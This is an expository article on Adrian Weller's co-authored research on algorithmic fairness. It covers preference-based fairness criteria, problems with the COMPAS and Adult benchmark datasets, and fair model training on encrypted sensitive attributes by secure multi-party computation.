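# Adrian Weller's Contributions to Algorithmic Fairness Research

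## Group fairness in classification and Weller's part in the research

Adrian Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning at the University of Cambridge and heads Safe and Ethical AI at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* page (July 2026), he also directs the Trust and Society programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He has co-written a series of papers on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions can discriminate against groups and how to detect and limit that discrimination.

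Three of those papers are central. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) proposed judging a decision system by what each group would prefer for itself. Its authors, in order, are Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, Krishna P. Gummadi and Weller. *Blind Justice* (2018) showed how to train and check fair models while data such as race stay encrypted. Its authors are Niki Kilbertus, Adrià Gascón, Matt Kusner, Michael Veale, Gummadi and Weller. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, concerns what rejected people must do to get a better answer. Its authors are Julius von Kügelgen, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Umang Bhatt, Valera, Weller and Bernhard Schölkopf. Weller is last of five authors on the first paper, last of six on the second and fifth of six on the third. Author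 order does not show who had which idea, so the ideas can be credited only to each team as a whole.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

All three papers deal with binary classification, sorting cases into two classes by a rule learned from past examples. A bank that decides on loans, for example, has a list of numbers $x_i$ for each past applicant $i$, called features (income, existing debts, years in the current job), and a label $y_i$, which is +1 if the applicant repaid and −1 if not. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score $\theta^\top x$, and approves the loan when the score is zero or higher. Training finds the weights $\theta$ that make the fewest or least costly mistakes on the past cases. The bank then applies the same weights to new applicants.

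Each applicant also has a sensitive attribute $z$, such as sex or race, which marks membership of a group that law or custom protects. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) took two ideas about such attributes from anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision depends partly on the person's sensitive attribute. Disparate impact occurs when outcomes harm one group more than another without adequate justification, whether or not anyone used the attribute. Weller did not co-write *Fairness Constraints*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2017, but his four co-authors on the preference paper wrote it, and the later work relies heavily on it.

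Deleting the attribute from the data prevents disparate treatment but does little for disparate impact, because other features can stand in for the missing one. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of car insurers that install tracking devices. A detailed record of how somebody drives might reveal group membership quite well, even if the insurer never asks about it. The labels can also reflect past unfairness. If a bank's loan officers turned down good applicants from one group, a classifier that learns from their decisions will continue to reject such applicants.

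To find out whether this is happening, someone has to compare outcomes across groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. A bank that refuses to collect data on race cannot check its loan decisions for racial disparity or train a model to reduce it. If the bank holds the data and uses them to adjust individual decisions, it commits disparate treatment and may be accused of reverse discrimination. The preference paper proposes loosening the ban on using the attribute in decisions, while *Blind Justice* keeps the ban and describes how to hide the attribute from the people who build and check the model.

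### Parity, the p%-rule and a constraint that approximates it

Treatment parity holds when the decision rule does not use the sensitive attribute. Impact parity holds when every group receives the beneficial outcome at the same rate. With $\hat{y}=1$ for an approved loan and two groups, that is

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1).$$

Exactly equal acceptance rates across groups are a strict standard, and the law does not require them. Anti-discrimination statutes contain no numerical formula for disparate impact, but the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports a rule of thumb called the 80% rule. Researchers generalise it to the p%-rule, which requires the lower group acceptance rate to be at least p per cent of the higher one. If the two groups' acceptance rates are $q_0$ and $q_1$, the rule is

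$$\frac{\min(q_0, q_1)}{\max(q_0, q_1)} \ge \frac{p}{100}.$$

If a bank approves 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from the other, the ratio is 60% and the bank fails an 80% rule. It could pass by raising the lower rate to 40%, or by cutting the higher rate to 37.5% and approving nobody new, since the rule depends only on the ratio. The second happened when Zafar and colleagues trained classifiers towards parity on a bank's marketing data, with age as the sensitive attribute. The classifiers reached parity purely by moving people in the favoured group from the positive class to the negative one, because that reduced accuracy the least.

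Building the p%-rule directly into training is hard. The ratio is not a convex function of the weights, so an optimisation routine has no guarantee of finding the best solution. Nor does the ratio change at all when the decision boundary shifts without crossing any applicant, which leaves the routine with no hint about which way to move. *Fairness Constraints* replaces the rule with something smoother. Training minimises the usual loss subject to

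$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar{z})\,\theta^\top x_i\right| \le c,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$ over the $n$ people in the training data. The quantity between the bars is the sample covariance between group membership and score, so the constraint is a cap on how strongly the two may move together. For a binary attribute it has a simple reading. A little algebra turns the sum into $\bar{z}(1-\bar{z})$ times the difference between the two groups' average scores. With groups of equal size and average scores of 0.5 and −0.3, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A threshold of $c = 0.05$ would force the gap in average scores down from 0.8 to 0.2 or less.

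The constraint is convex for linear classifiers, so training stays tractable. Lowering $c$ towards zero brings acceptance rates closer together but usually reduces accuracy. The attribute $z$ is used only during training. The bank then computes $\theta^\top x$ for a new applicant without using $z$, so the method satisfies treatment parity while pushing towards impact parity.

But limiting the gap between average scores does not necessarily limit the gap between acceptance rates. Imagine four applicants in one group with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in the other with −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies the constraint at any covariance threshold. Yet it approves three people in the first group and one in the second, which is 33% on the p%-rule. On the two real datasets in *Fairness Constraints*, lower covariance consistently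 went with a higher p% value. Zafar and colleagues state that they observed this link but did not derive it, and that it depends on the classifier and the data. The same caveat applies to the preference paper, which trains its parity baseline with this method, and to *Blind Justice*, which enforces the same constraint on encrypted data.

### Why the criteria conflict

Impact parity is one criterion among several, and some of the popular ones exclude each other. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate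 impact*, showed that both sides could be right. If $b$ is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people rated high-risk who do, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

In Chouldechova's version of the data, $b$ is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose that PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones, and adjusting the score cannot remove this difference while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found a similar conflict at about the same time. If a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in both groups, then in general the groups cannot match on both the average score of reoffenders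 and the average score of non-reoffenders.

Calling a classifier "fair" therefore depends on a choice of criterion, which can be contested. Chouldechova sets aside impact parity for predicting reoffending because she considers it hard to justify there. The preference paper nonetheless measures each group's benefit on COMPAS as the share of the group that the classifier labels unlikely to reoffend. Its definitions also allow this share to be calculated only among people who did not reoffend, which would be closer to ProPublica's complaint.

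### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Most of the experimental evidence in this field comes from a few public datasets. Adult appears in all three central papers and COMPAS in the first two.

The COMPAS data cover people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014, matched by ProPublica's reporters to later arrest records. The file that most researchers use has 7,214 people, and the usual task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept people in the file if it had observed them for two years or if they had reoffended, so people scored too late to be observed for two years were included only if they reoffended. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes false positive and false negative rates,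 but it does change anything that depends on the base rate. The preference paper's subset of 5,278 Black and white defendants has a reoffending rate of 47%, so it very likely includes these extra reoffenders.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, describe deeper problems that cleaning the file would not fix. The label records re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Police officers record race inconsistently, and the criminal-history features carry over any bias in earlier arrests. Outcomes are also visible only for people whom a judge released. Measurements of accuracy and fairness based on such labels may both be wrong, by different amounts for different groups. Bao and colleagues conclude that these data are a poor fit for benchmarking. Miri Zilka, Bradley Butcher and Weller took up the same problem in a 2022 survey, whose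 abstract is on the University of Cambridge's *Fairness* page. They warn that researchers often use COMPAS without properly considering its context, and they provide documentation for 15 criminal justice datasets.

Adult has a less obvious flaw. It has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data to their source and found that the problem is the $50,000 cut-off. In 1994, that was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Almost nine in ten people in those two groups therefore have the same label, and a classifier can be right about most of them by almost always answering "no". A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate on the whole dataset and 92.7% accurate on women, whereas classifiers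 are usually less accurate on disadvantaged groups.

To test the effect of the cut-off, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and varied the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. Three standard methods for equalising acceptance rates reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000, which is close to the median, than near $50,000. A finding that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult may therefore partly depend on the cut-off. They offer replacement datasets from newer census surveys, on which the effect of the same method varies widely between US states.

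The labels in Adult also show what impact parity requires. In the version that the preference paper uses, 31% of men and 11% of women are above the income threshold. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would score about 36% on the p%-rule, so a classifier that passes an 80% rule must contradict the labels for many people. *Fairness Constraints* defends this where the labels record biased past decisions, and recommends comparing error rates where the ground truth is known. Adult doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its labels are based on people's actual incomes, which discrimination at work may have affected.

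Researchers still use both datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes them as de facto benchmarks but acknowledges their problems, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses COMPAS as its case study.

### Related papers from 2018

Weller also co-wrote three papers in 2018 covering more than the rates at which groups receive good outcomes. At the AAAI conference, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Zafar, Gummadi and Weller treated fairness as a property of the decision process and used surveys to find which input features people consider fair to use. They found that choosing features accordingly reduced the fairness of outcomes only a little but always reduced accuracy. For The Web Conference (WWW), Grgić-Hlača, Elissa Redmiles, Gummadi and Weller surveyed 576 people about predicting criminal risk. From a person's ratings of eight properties of a feature,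 such as relevance and reliability, they could predict with over 85% accuracy whether that person would call the feature fair. At KDD, a data-mining conference, Till Speicher, Hoda Heidari, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi, Adish Singla, Weller and Zafar used inequality indices from economics to measure how unfair an algorithm is, and showed that reducing inequality between groups can increase inequality within them.

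## Fairness as what each group would prefer

Impact parity compares one group's outcomes with another's. In the preference paper, Zafar and colleagues instead compare each group's outcomes with what the same group would have received under a different rule. Under this standard, a bank could approve men and women at different rates, and apply different rules to them, as long as neither group would do better under the alternative rule.

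### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Group benefit is the share of a group's members who receive the beneficial outcome from a classifier $\theta$:

$$B_z(\theta) = P(\hat{y}_\theta = 1 \mid z).$$

A group-conditional classifier has a separate rule $\theta_z$ for each group. It satisfies preferred treatment if every group does at least as well under its own rule as it would under any other group's:

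$$B_z(\theta_z) \ge B_z(\theta_{z'}) \quad \text{for all groups } z, z'.$$

Preferred impact needs a baseline, which is some classifier $\theta'$ that already satisfies impact parity. A new classifier offers preferred impact over this baseline if no group loses by the change:

$$B_z(\theta_z) \ge B_z(\theta') \quad \text{for all groups } z.$$

Suppose a bank has one rule for group A and another for group B, and could also use a single parity rule for everybody.

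| | Rule for A | Rule for B | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A approved | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Share of group B approved | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Each group does best under its own rule, so the pair of rules satisfies preferred treatment. It also satisfies preferred impact, because both groups have approval rates above the parity rule's 40%. It fails impact parity because the rates differ, at 60% for group A and 50% for group B. A pair of rules can satisfy preferred treatment without satisfying preferred impact. If the parity rule approved 55% of each group, group B would do worse under the separate rules, so preferred impact would fail, but preferred treatment would still hold.

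Both criteria are less strict than the parity notions they replace. A bank that applies one rule to everyone satisfies preferred treatment, since swapping identical rules changes nothing. The parity baseline likewise satisfies preferred impact, since no group does worse than under the baseline itself. The most accurate classifier under either new criterion is therefore at least as accurate as the best one under the corresponding parity criterion, given enough data and an optimiser that finds it.

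Preferred treatment comes from the economics of fair division, where a division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Zafar and colleagues apply this test to groups and treat the decision rules as the shares. Preferred impact comes from John Nash's bargaining problem of 1950, in which two parties try to agree on how to divide a surplus. If they fail, each keeps a fixed fallback, called the disagreement point. Here the fallback is what each group gets under parity.

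The analogy with bargaining is imperfect. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, whereas under preferred impact the decision maker chooses whatever is most accurate, so one group may receive the whole gain. If a bank can afford only as many loans as the parity rule would approve, there is nothing extra to divide. One group can then gain only at the other's expense, and preferred impact reduces to impact parity.

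### Training with sums instead of counts

Ideally, training would find the rules with the fewest mistakes, subject to constraints on how many people each rule approves. Counts are as hard to optimise as the p%-rule, so Zafar and colleagues minimise a standard convex loss and replace each count with a sum of positive scores. For preferred treatment, the constraint becomes

$$\sum_{x \in D_z} \max(0, \theta_z^\top x) \ \ge \sum_{x \in D_z} \max(0, \theta_{z'}^\top x),$$

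where $D_z$ is the set of people in group $z$ in the training data. A rejected person adds nothing to the sum and an approved person adds their score.

Each sum is a convex function of the weights, but requiring one convex function to exceed another does not make a convex problem. A convex-concave program replaces the left-hand sum with its tangent at the current weights, which leaves a convex problem that the solver can solve reliably. The solver then takes a new tangent at the solution and repeats until the weights settle. The tangent never lies above the true sum, so weights that satisfy the simplified constraint also satisfy the original. The final weights may be only locally optimal. Preferred impact is somewhat easier because the right-hand side is a constant computed from the fixed parity baseline.

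The sum can be a poor substitute for the count of people approved. A rule that gives one person a score of 10 and rejects everyone else has a sum of 10, while a rule that gives ten people 0.5 each has a sum of 5. Under the constraint, the first rule counts as better for the group, although it approves one person instead of ten. Doubling all of a rule's weights also doubles its sum without changing any decisions. The loss and the penalty on large weights discourage this but do not rule it out.

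Zafar and colleagues partly guard against such failures by checking actual group benefits on validation data when they choose the penalty. On real datasets, they count a constraint as satisfied if the achieved and required benefits are within 90% of each other and differ by at most 0.03, so a group may still slightly prefer the other rule.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, later ran the method on five datasets with several sensitive attributes at once. Adult had 12 groups, defined by gender, immigrant status and marital status. Each group had its own rule, which they compared with the 11 others and with a single pooled rule. They found three significant violations in 144 comparisons on test data, and some preferences were violated even on the training data. But they counted a violation when another rule would classify a group more accurately, whereas Zafar and colleagues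 define benefit as the approval rate. The result therefore shows a weakness of training with smooth substitutes but does not directly test preferred treatment.

### What the experiments found

Zafar and colleagues first generated 20,000 points with two features and roughly equal numbers in each class. They built the data so that unconstrained rules would treat the two groups very differently, with 16% of group 0 and 85% of group 1 in the positive class. A second set of 4,000 points needed curved decision boundaries, for which they used a support vector machine. The accuracies were:

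| Classifier | 20,000 points, linear | 4,000 points, curved |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, separate rules | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Parity, one rule | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 0.84 |

On the linear data, parity reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Preferred treatment barely reduced accuracy, but it also changed the groups' benefits very little. Group 0 had been slightly better off under group 1's rule (0.20 against 0.16), and a small shift of the boundaries removed that advantage. Afterwards group 0 had a benefit of 0.20 and group 1 had 0.84, or 24% on the p%-rule, so the original gap was nearly unchanged.

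Preferred impact changed more. The parity classifier equalised benefits by wrongly accepting people in group 0 and wrongly rejecting people in group 1, while the preferred impact classifier did only the first. Some envy remained, since group 1 would have received a benefit of 0.96 under group 0's rule, against 0.86 under its own. A classifier that met both criteria was about as accurate as one that met preferred impact alone. For a bank, wrongly accepting people means lending to people who will default. This error has the same weight in the accuracy figures as turning away a good customer, but Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a lender may see it differently.

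The comparison also changes both the impact parity requirement and the use of the sensitive attribute. The parity classifier has to use one rule for everyone, while the others may use a separate rule for each group. None of the five classifiers tested combines separate rules with equal acceptance rates, so it is unclear how much each change contributes to the gain.

The real-data experiments used COMPAS, Adult and records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Zafar and colleagues averaged the results over five random splits of each dataset. In all three, at least one group would have done better under the other group's unconstrained rule. With preferred treatment, neither group would have done better under the other's rule, and accuracy matched that of the unconstrained classifier, but the results did not satisfy preferred impact. Preferred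 impact was more accurate than parity on all three datasets, by the largest margin on the police data.

The margin on the police data may be due in large part to how Zafar and colleagues prepared the data. About 97% of the people stopped had no weapon, so a classifier could be 97% accurate by labelling everyone unarmed. To make the classes equal, the researchers discarded most of the unarmed people. Before that, 97% of Black and 85% of white pedestrians were unarmed; afterwards, 57% and 17% were. A perfect classifier would therefore score about 88% on the p%-rule on the original data but only 29% on the balanced data. Balancing created most of the disparity that the parity classifier had to remove, and it probably made parity appear to reduce accuracy more than it would in practice.

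Imposing both criteria together beat parity on COMPAS and the police data, but did slightly worse on Adult. In theory, the Adult result should not happen, because the parity classifier satisfies both criteria. Zafar and colleagues suspect that splitting the data left each rule with too few examples. That may be part of the reason, but the training data included about 10,000 women, which is plenty for a logistic regression. The substitute constraint and the local solver are also plausible causes.

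### People inside the group

A group can prefer a rule that many of its members dislike. Suppose a group has 100 loan applicants, and one rule approves applicants 1 to 50 while another approves applicants 46 to 100. The group prefers the second rule because it approves 55 people instead of 50, although 45 people who would get loans under the first rule are denied them under the second. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a stricter version of their criterion, in which every member must prefer the group's rule, but they leave it to later work.

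In *Envy-Free Classification* (2018), Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues applied the idea to individuals. They object that group criteria can produce outcomes that are "patently unfair to individuals". Instead, they let each person have their own utility for each outcome and require that nobody prefer another person's outcome (or lottery over outcomes) to their own. They also studied whether a classifier that is envy-free on a sample stays nearly so for the whole population. With no restriction on the classifier, this may require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features, but a fairly small sample is enough for mixtures of classifiers from a sufficiently simple family.

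Individual envy-freeness works well for advertisements, where tastes differ, but badly for loans, where everyone wants the same outcome. Any rejected applicant envies any approved one, so the bank must give everyone the same chance of a loan, regardless of whether they can repay. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) use a career fair to illustrate the problem. Three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer, and giving each their favourite seems fair. Individual fairness, an older criterion that requires similar outcomes for similar people, forbids this. Envy-freeness allows it, but forbids turning away a fourth student with much lower grades who wants the same interview as the first.

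Their solution combines the two criteria. Write $\pi(i)$ for what person $i$ gets, $d(i,j)$ for how different two people are in relevant respects, and $D$ for how different two outcomes are. For every pair $i, j$ there must be some alternative outcome $p$ such that

$$D(p, \pi(j)) \le d(i,j) \quad \text{and} \quad i \text{ likes } \pi(i) \text{ at least as much as } p.$$

Person $i$ must therefore like their outcome at least as much as some outcome that individual fairness would have allowed relative to $j$. The three students can have their favourites, and the fourth has no complaint if the grades differ enough. Any policy that satisfies individual fairness or envy-freeness also satisfies this criterion. However, someone still has to supply $d$, and Balcan and colleagues had turned to envy-freeness because they considered a credible measure of similarity unrealistic.

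### Parity as the baseline and as the goal

Whether a classifier offers preferred impact depends on which parity classifier serves as the baseline. A bank that rejects everyone satisfies impact parity, and any classifier offers preferred impact over that baseline. Zafar and colleagues avoid this problem by training the baseline for accuracy, but the baseline then depends on the labels, the training method and the covariance threshold, all of which the decision maker controls. A regulator who wanted to use preferred impact would have to fix the baseline in advance.

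An early critique, *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), drew two further objections from economics. The first is that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and the second is that it can be very hard to compute whether an efficient envy-free division exists. The first is serious, as the gap between 0.20 and 0.84 in the synthetic experiment shows. The second matters less for classifiers than for scarce goods, because applying one rule to everybody is always envy-free in the group sense.

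Zafar and colleagues grant that parity may sometimes be the right goal. Ustun and colleagues consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment or impact may amount to wrongful discrimination, and preference guarantees appropriate for medicine, where the aim is to do the best for each patient without harming anyone. This division seems sensible because, if the labels record past discrimination, a rule that predicts them more accurately for each group can reproduce that discrimination without causing envy between the groups.

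### Separate rules and discrimination law

A group-conditional classifier uses the sensitive attribute in every decision, which is disparate treatment by definition. Zafar and colleagues argue that preferred treatment avoids the charge of reverse discrimination, because no group would be collectively better off by switching membership. This may not satisfy a man whom the men's rule rejects and the women's rule would have accepted, because the argument concerns the average outcome for men rather than his own. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) defines a criterion closer to his complaint, prejudice freeness, under which nobody regrets their group membership after learning the decision.

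Courts may not accept good intentions as a defence. In the 2009 JFS case, about a school's admissions, a UK Supreme Court judgment treated a decision as direct discrimination if its ground was inherently racial, "however worthy or benign the motive" (quoted in Kelly Lyth's training slides). According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), fairness methods that rely on protected group membership appear at first sight to breach equal treatment under EU law unless they count as justified positive action (measures to redress past discrimination).

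Weller returned to this problem in *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (Simons, Adams Bhatti and Weller, 2021), which works through a hypothetical discrimination suit against Facebook. He and his co-authors argue that when the outcome a model predicts is unevenly distributed across racial groups, using the model to advance racial justice will often require deliberately taking race into account. The law could respond in three ways. It could keep insisting on blindness to difference, which permits models that compound existing disadvantage. It could name a narrow set of domains in which institutions may use protected characteristics to reduce unequal outcomes. Or it could place a positive duty on institutions to consider how best to advance equality of outcomes, and let them use those characteristics to do so.

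The second and third options would make some group-conditional classifiers lawful, but not necessarily the ones in the preference paper. Both options permit the use of race or sex to reduce inequality, whereas preferred treatment permits it to improve accuracy and can leave inequality unchanged. A preferred impact classifier that raised the benefit of a disadvantaged group would be more likely to be lawful.

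### Accuracy as the benefit, and groups that lose

In medicine, the approval rate is a poor measure of benefit because nobody gains from a wrong diagnosis. Ustun and colleagues therefore assume that each group prefers the classifier that makes the fewest errors on its members. They keep envy-freeness but replace the parity baseline with a pooled classifier, trained on everyone without the sensitive attribute. Their "rationality" condition requires each group's own classifier to have an error rate on that group no higher than the pooled classifier's.

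The paper gives an example in which the best rule for group A is the worst for group B. With separate rules, each group has an error rate of 33%. A single classifier trained on both groups follows the best rule for group A, which is slightly larger, and misclassifies 67% of group B. Requiring that classifier to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%, which is still worse than with separate rules.

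Separate rules need enough data from each group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017), which proposed training a separate classifier for each group at about the same time as Zafar and colleagues, borrowed data from other groups when one was too small. Ustun and colleagues instead decide which attributes to split on. Their procedure grows a tree of groups, minimises the number of errors directly by integer programming, and discards any tree for which a test on held-out data detects a violation of the groups' preferences. This version had no significant violations on the test data for any of the five datasets. However, the tests presume that preferences hold unless the data show otherwise, so they could easily miss harm to a small group.

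Practitioners usually use group membership more crudely, as one more input to a single model. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested this on sleep apnoea screening in 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age group reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The model could add one fixed amount for sex and another for age group, but could not represent a combination whose effect differed from the sum of the two. These two groups had 123 and 49 members, so the increases amount to errors on about three more women and one or two more men, though the pattern also appeared in test data.

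More recent work confirms both the harm and the difficulty of proving it. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race reduced the overall error by 0.26 percentage points but raised it by 2.16 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45, a group of about 15 of the 696 patients in the test set. They also proved that with such data, in the worst case, any test of whether every group gains at least 0.2 points would be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they predicted the length of stay itself, all four groups gained and the test did not have this problem.

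Sometimes there is little accuracy to gain. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, removing race from four kinds of model lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.002. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing age lowered the AUROC more, by up to 0.008 in one of the two prediction tasks.

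*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examined models that produce artificial records to use in place of real ones. Modelling each group separately kept the majority's patterns from dominating. But with strong differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's data, the separate models became less useful overall and disadvantaged the minority, because the same noise distorts a small group's statistics more.

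In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) try to achieve rationality and envy-freeness without using sensitive attributes. Their algorithm learns to divide people into groups from their other features while training a classifier for each group, so a bank could use it without asking anyone's race. But the algorithm is designed to meet these conditions for the groups it finds, and women or members of a racial minority may be scattered across several of them. Checking whether they are better off still requires data on sex or race.

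## Training and checking fair models without seeing sensitive attributes

A bank that wants to test its loan model for racial disparity has to know its applicants' race, and applicants may not want to reveal it. The bank could ask a trusted third party to collect the data and do the testing. Kilbertus and colleagues object that applicants must still tell somebody, who might later be hacked, and that the bank must hand over a model it may consider a trade secret. *Blind Justice* replaces the trusted party with secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic methods that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In Andrew Yao's classic 1982 example, two millionaires find out who is richer without either revealing their wealth.

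### Three parties and three tasks

The parties are the users (here, loan applicants), a modeller (the bank) and a regulator, such as a data protection authority. As in *Fairness Constraints*, the finished model does not use the sensitive attribute. In all three tasks, only the user knows their sensitive attribute, and only the modeller knows the model's weights.

| Task | Who sees the users' other data | Result |
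|---|---|---|
| Certification | Regulator | Both parties learn whether the model meets the fairness criterion |
| Fair training | Modeller | The modeller gets a model that meets the criterion |
| Decision verification | Regulator | The user and regulator learn whether the certified model gives the same decision |

Users could in principle run the computation among themselves, but it would be far slower and all of them would have to be online at once. With a regulator as the second party, a user needs only a web browser. Users can also encrypt all their data instead of just the sensitive attribute. This doubles the amount of computation and prevents the modeller from exploring the data to build a better model and the regulator from checking that users submitted correct data.

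### Secret sharing and the model's fingerprint

Users encrypt the attribute by additive secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking shares. The real protocol works modulo $2^{64}$, but this example uses modulo 16, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 15. If a user's attribute is 1, her browser draws a random number from 0 to 15, say 11, and sends it to the regulator. It sends the modeller 1 − 11 = −10, which is 6 modulo 16. Adding the shares gives 6 + 11 = 17, which is 1 modulo 16, the original attribute. The modeller can't work out the attribute from 6 alone, because an attribute of 0 and a random number of 10 would also give 6, and the browser is as likely to draw 10 as 11. The regulator can't work it out either, because 11 was drawn at random, whatever the attribute.

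The two parties can add secrets without communicating. If a second user has attribute 0 and draws 3, the modeller receives 13 and the regulator 3. The modeller's two shares add up to 19, which reduces to 3 after subtracting 16, and the regulator's add up to 14. Adding 3 and 14 gives 17, which reduces to 1, the number of users with attribute 1.

Multiplication needs some preparation. The parties first generate shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$, without either party knowing the numbers themselves. To multiply two secrets $u$ and $v$, they reveal only $e = u - a$ and $f = v - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are random. Then

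$$uv = ef + fa + eb + c.$$

Since $e$ and $f$ are now public, each party can work out its share of the result alone. For example, if $u=3$, $v=5$, $a=7$ and $b=2$, then $c$ is 14, $e$ is 12 and $f$ is 3, so the sum is 36 + 21 + 24 + 14 = 95, which is 15 modulo 16. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers, so the modeller and regulator prepare a large stock in advance, such as overnight.

During certification, the parties also compute a cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of the model's weights inside MPC, which takes a fraction of a second. A hash is a short string that is in practice unique to its input and can't be used to recover it, so the regulator can keep it as a fingerprint of the model without learning the weights. If an applicant later challenges a loan rejection, the modeller enters the certified model into a new joint computation. The protocol hashes the model again and, if the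 result matches the regulator's copy, applies the model to the applicant's features. If the certified model would have approved the loan, the modeller must have used a different one.

### Training with fixed-point numbers

MPC is poorly suited to almost all operations other than adding and multiplying whole numbers. Ordinary training software uses floating-point numbers, which stay precise whether they are very large or very small. In 2018, the best MPC implementations took more than 15 milliseconds to multiply two of them. Scoring one batch of 64 people from the Adult dataset, with 51 features each, takes 3,264 multiplications, or about 49 seconds at that speed if they run one after another. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use fixed-point numbers, with 16 binary digits before the point and 16 after. These are much faster, but large values can overflow and small ones can round to zero.

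This rules out the solver that Zafar and colleagues used for the same covariance constraint in *Fairness Constraints*. That solver works through a series of quadratic programs, which takes too long in MPC. Between programs, it updates an estimate of the loss function's curvature by dividing by data-dependent numbers that become small as training converges. These divisions easily overflow or underflow in fixed-point arithmetic.

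Stochastic gradient descent is simpler. It takes a small batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. To include the fairness constraint, Kilbertus and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\max(0,\ |A\theta| - c),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the loss on one person, $A\theta$ is the covariance between group membership and score, and $c$ is now the covariance threshold. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows at every step at which the model violates the constraint, so violations become more and more expensive. $A$ holds the covariance of each feature with group membership. It does not depend on the weights, so the parties compute it once at the start. Criteria that depend on error rates, such as equal true positive rates, require another computation on the encrypted attributes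 at each step and therefore cost more.

Two operations remain awkward in MPC. Logistic regression converts a score $s$ into a probability with the curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is very slow to compute in MPC. Kilbertus and colleagues replace the curve with three straight lines: 0 for scores below −0.5, $s + 0.5$ for scores from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 above that. This is crude, since the true value at a score of 0.5 is 0.62, not 1, but a closer approximation with more pieces did no better in any experiment. The other operation is division, which is needed for every average over a batch. They use batches of 64 examples and cut each dataset to a power of two, because dividing by a power of two only requires shifting binary digits.

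### Speed and accuracy

Kilbertus and colleagues timed the encrypted version on a laptop with five real datasets. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Certification | Ten epochs of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 250 ms | 1 min |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 288 ms | 7 min |
| Adult | 16,384 | 802 ms | 43 min |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 827 ms | 51 min |
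| New York stop-and-frisk | 65,536 | 765 ms | 111 min |

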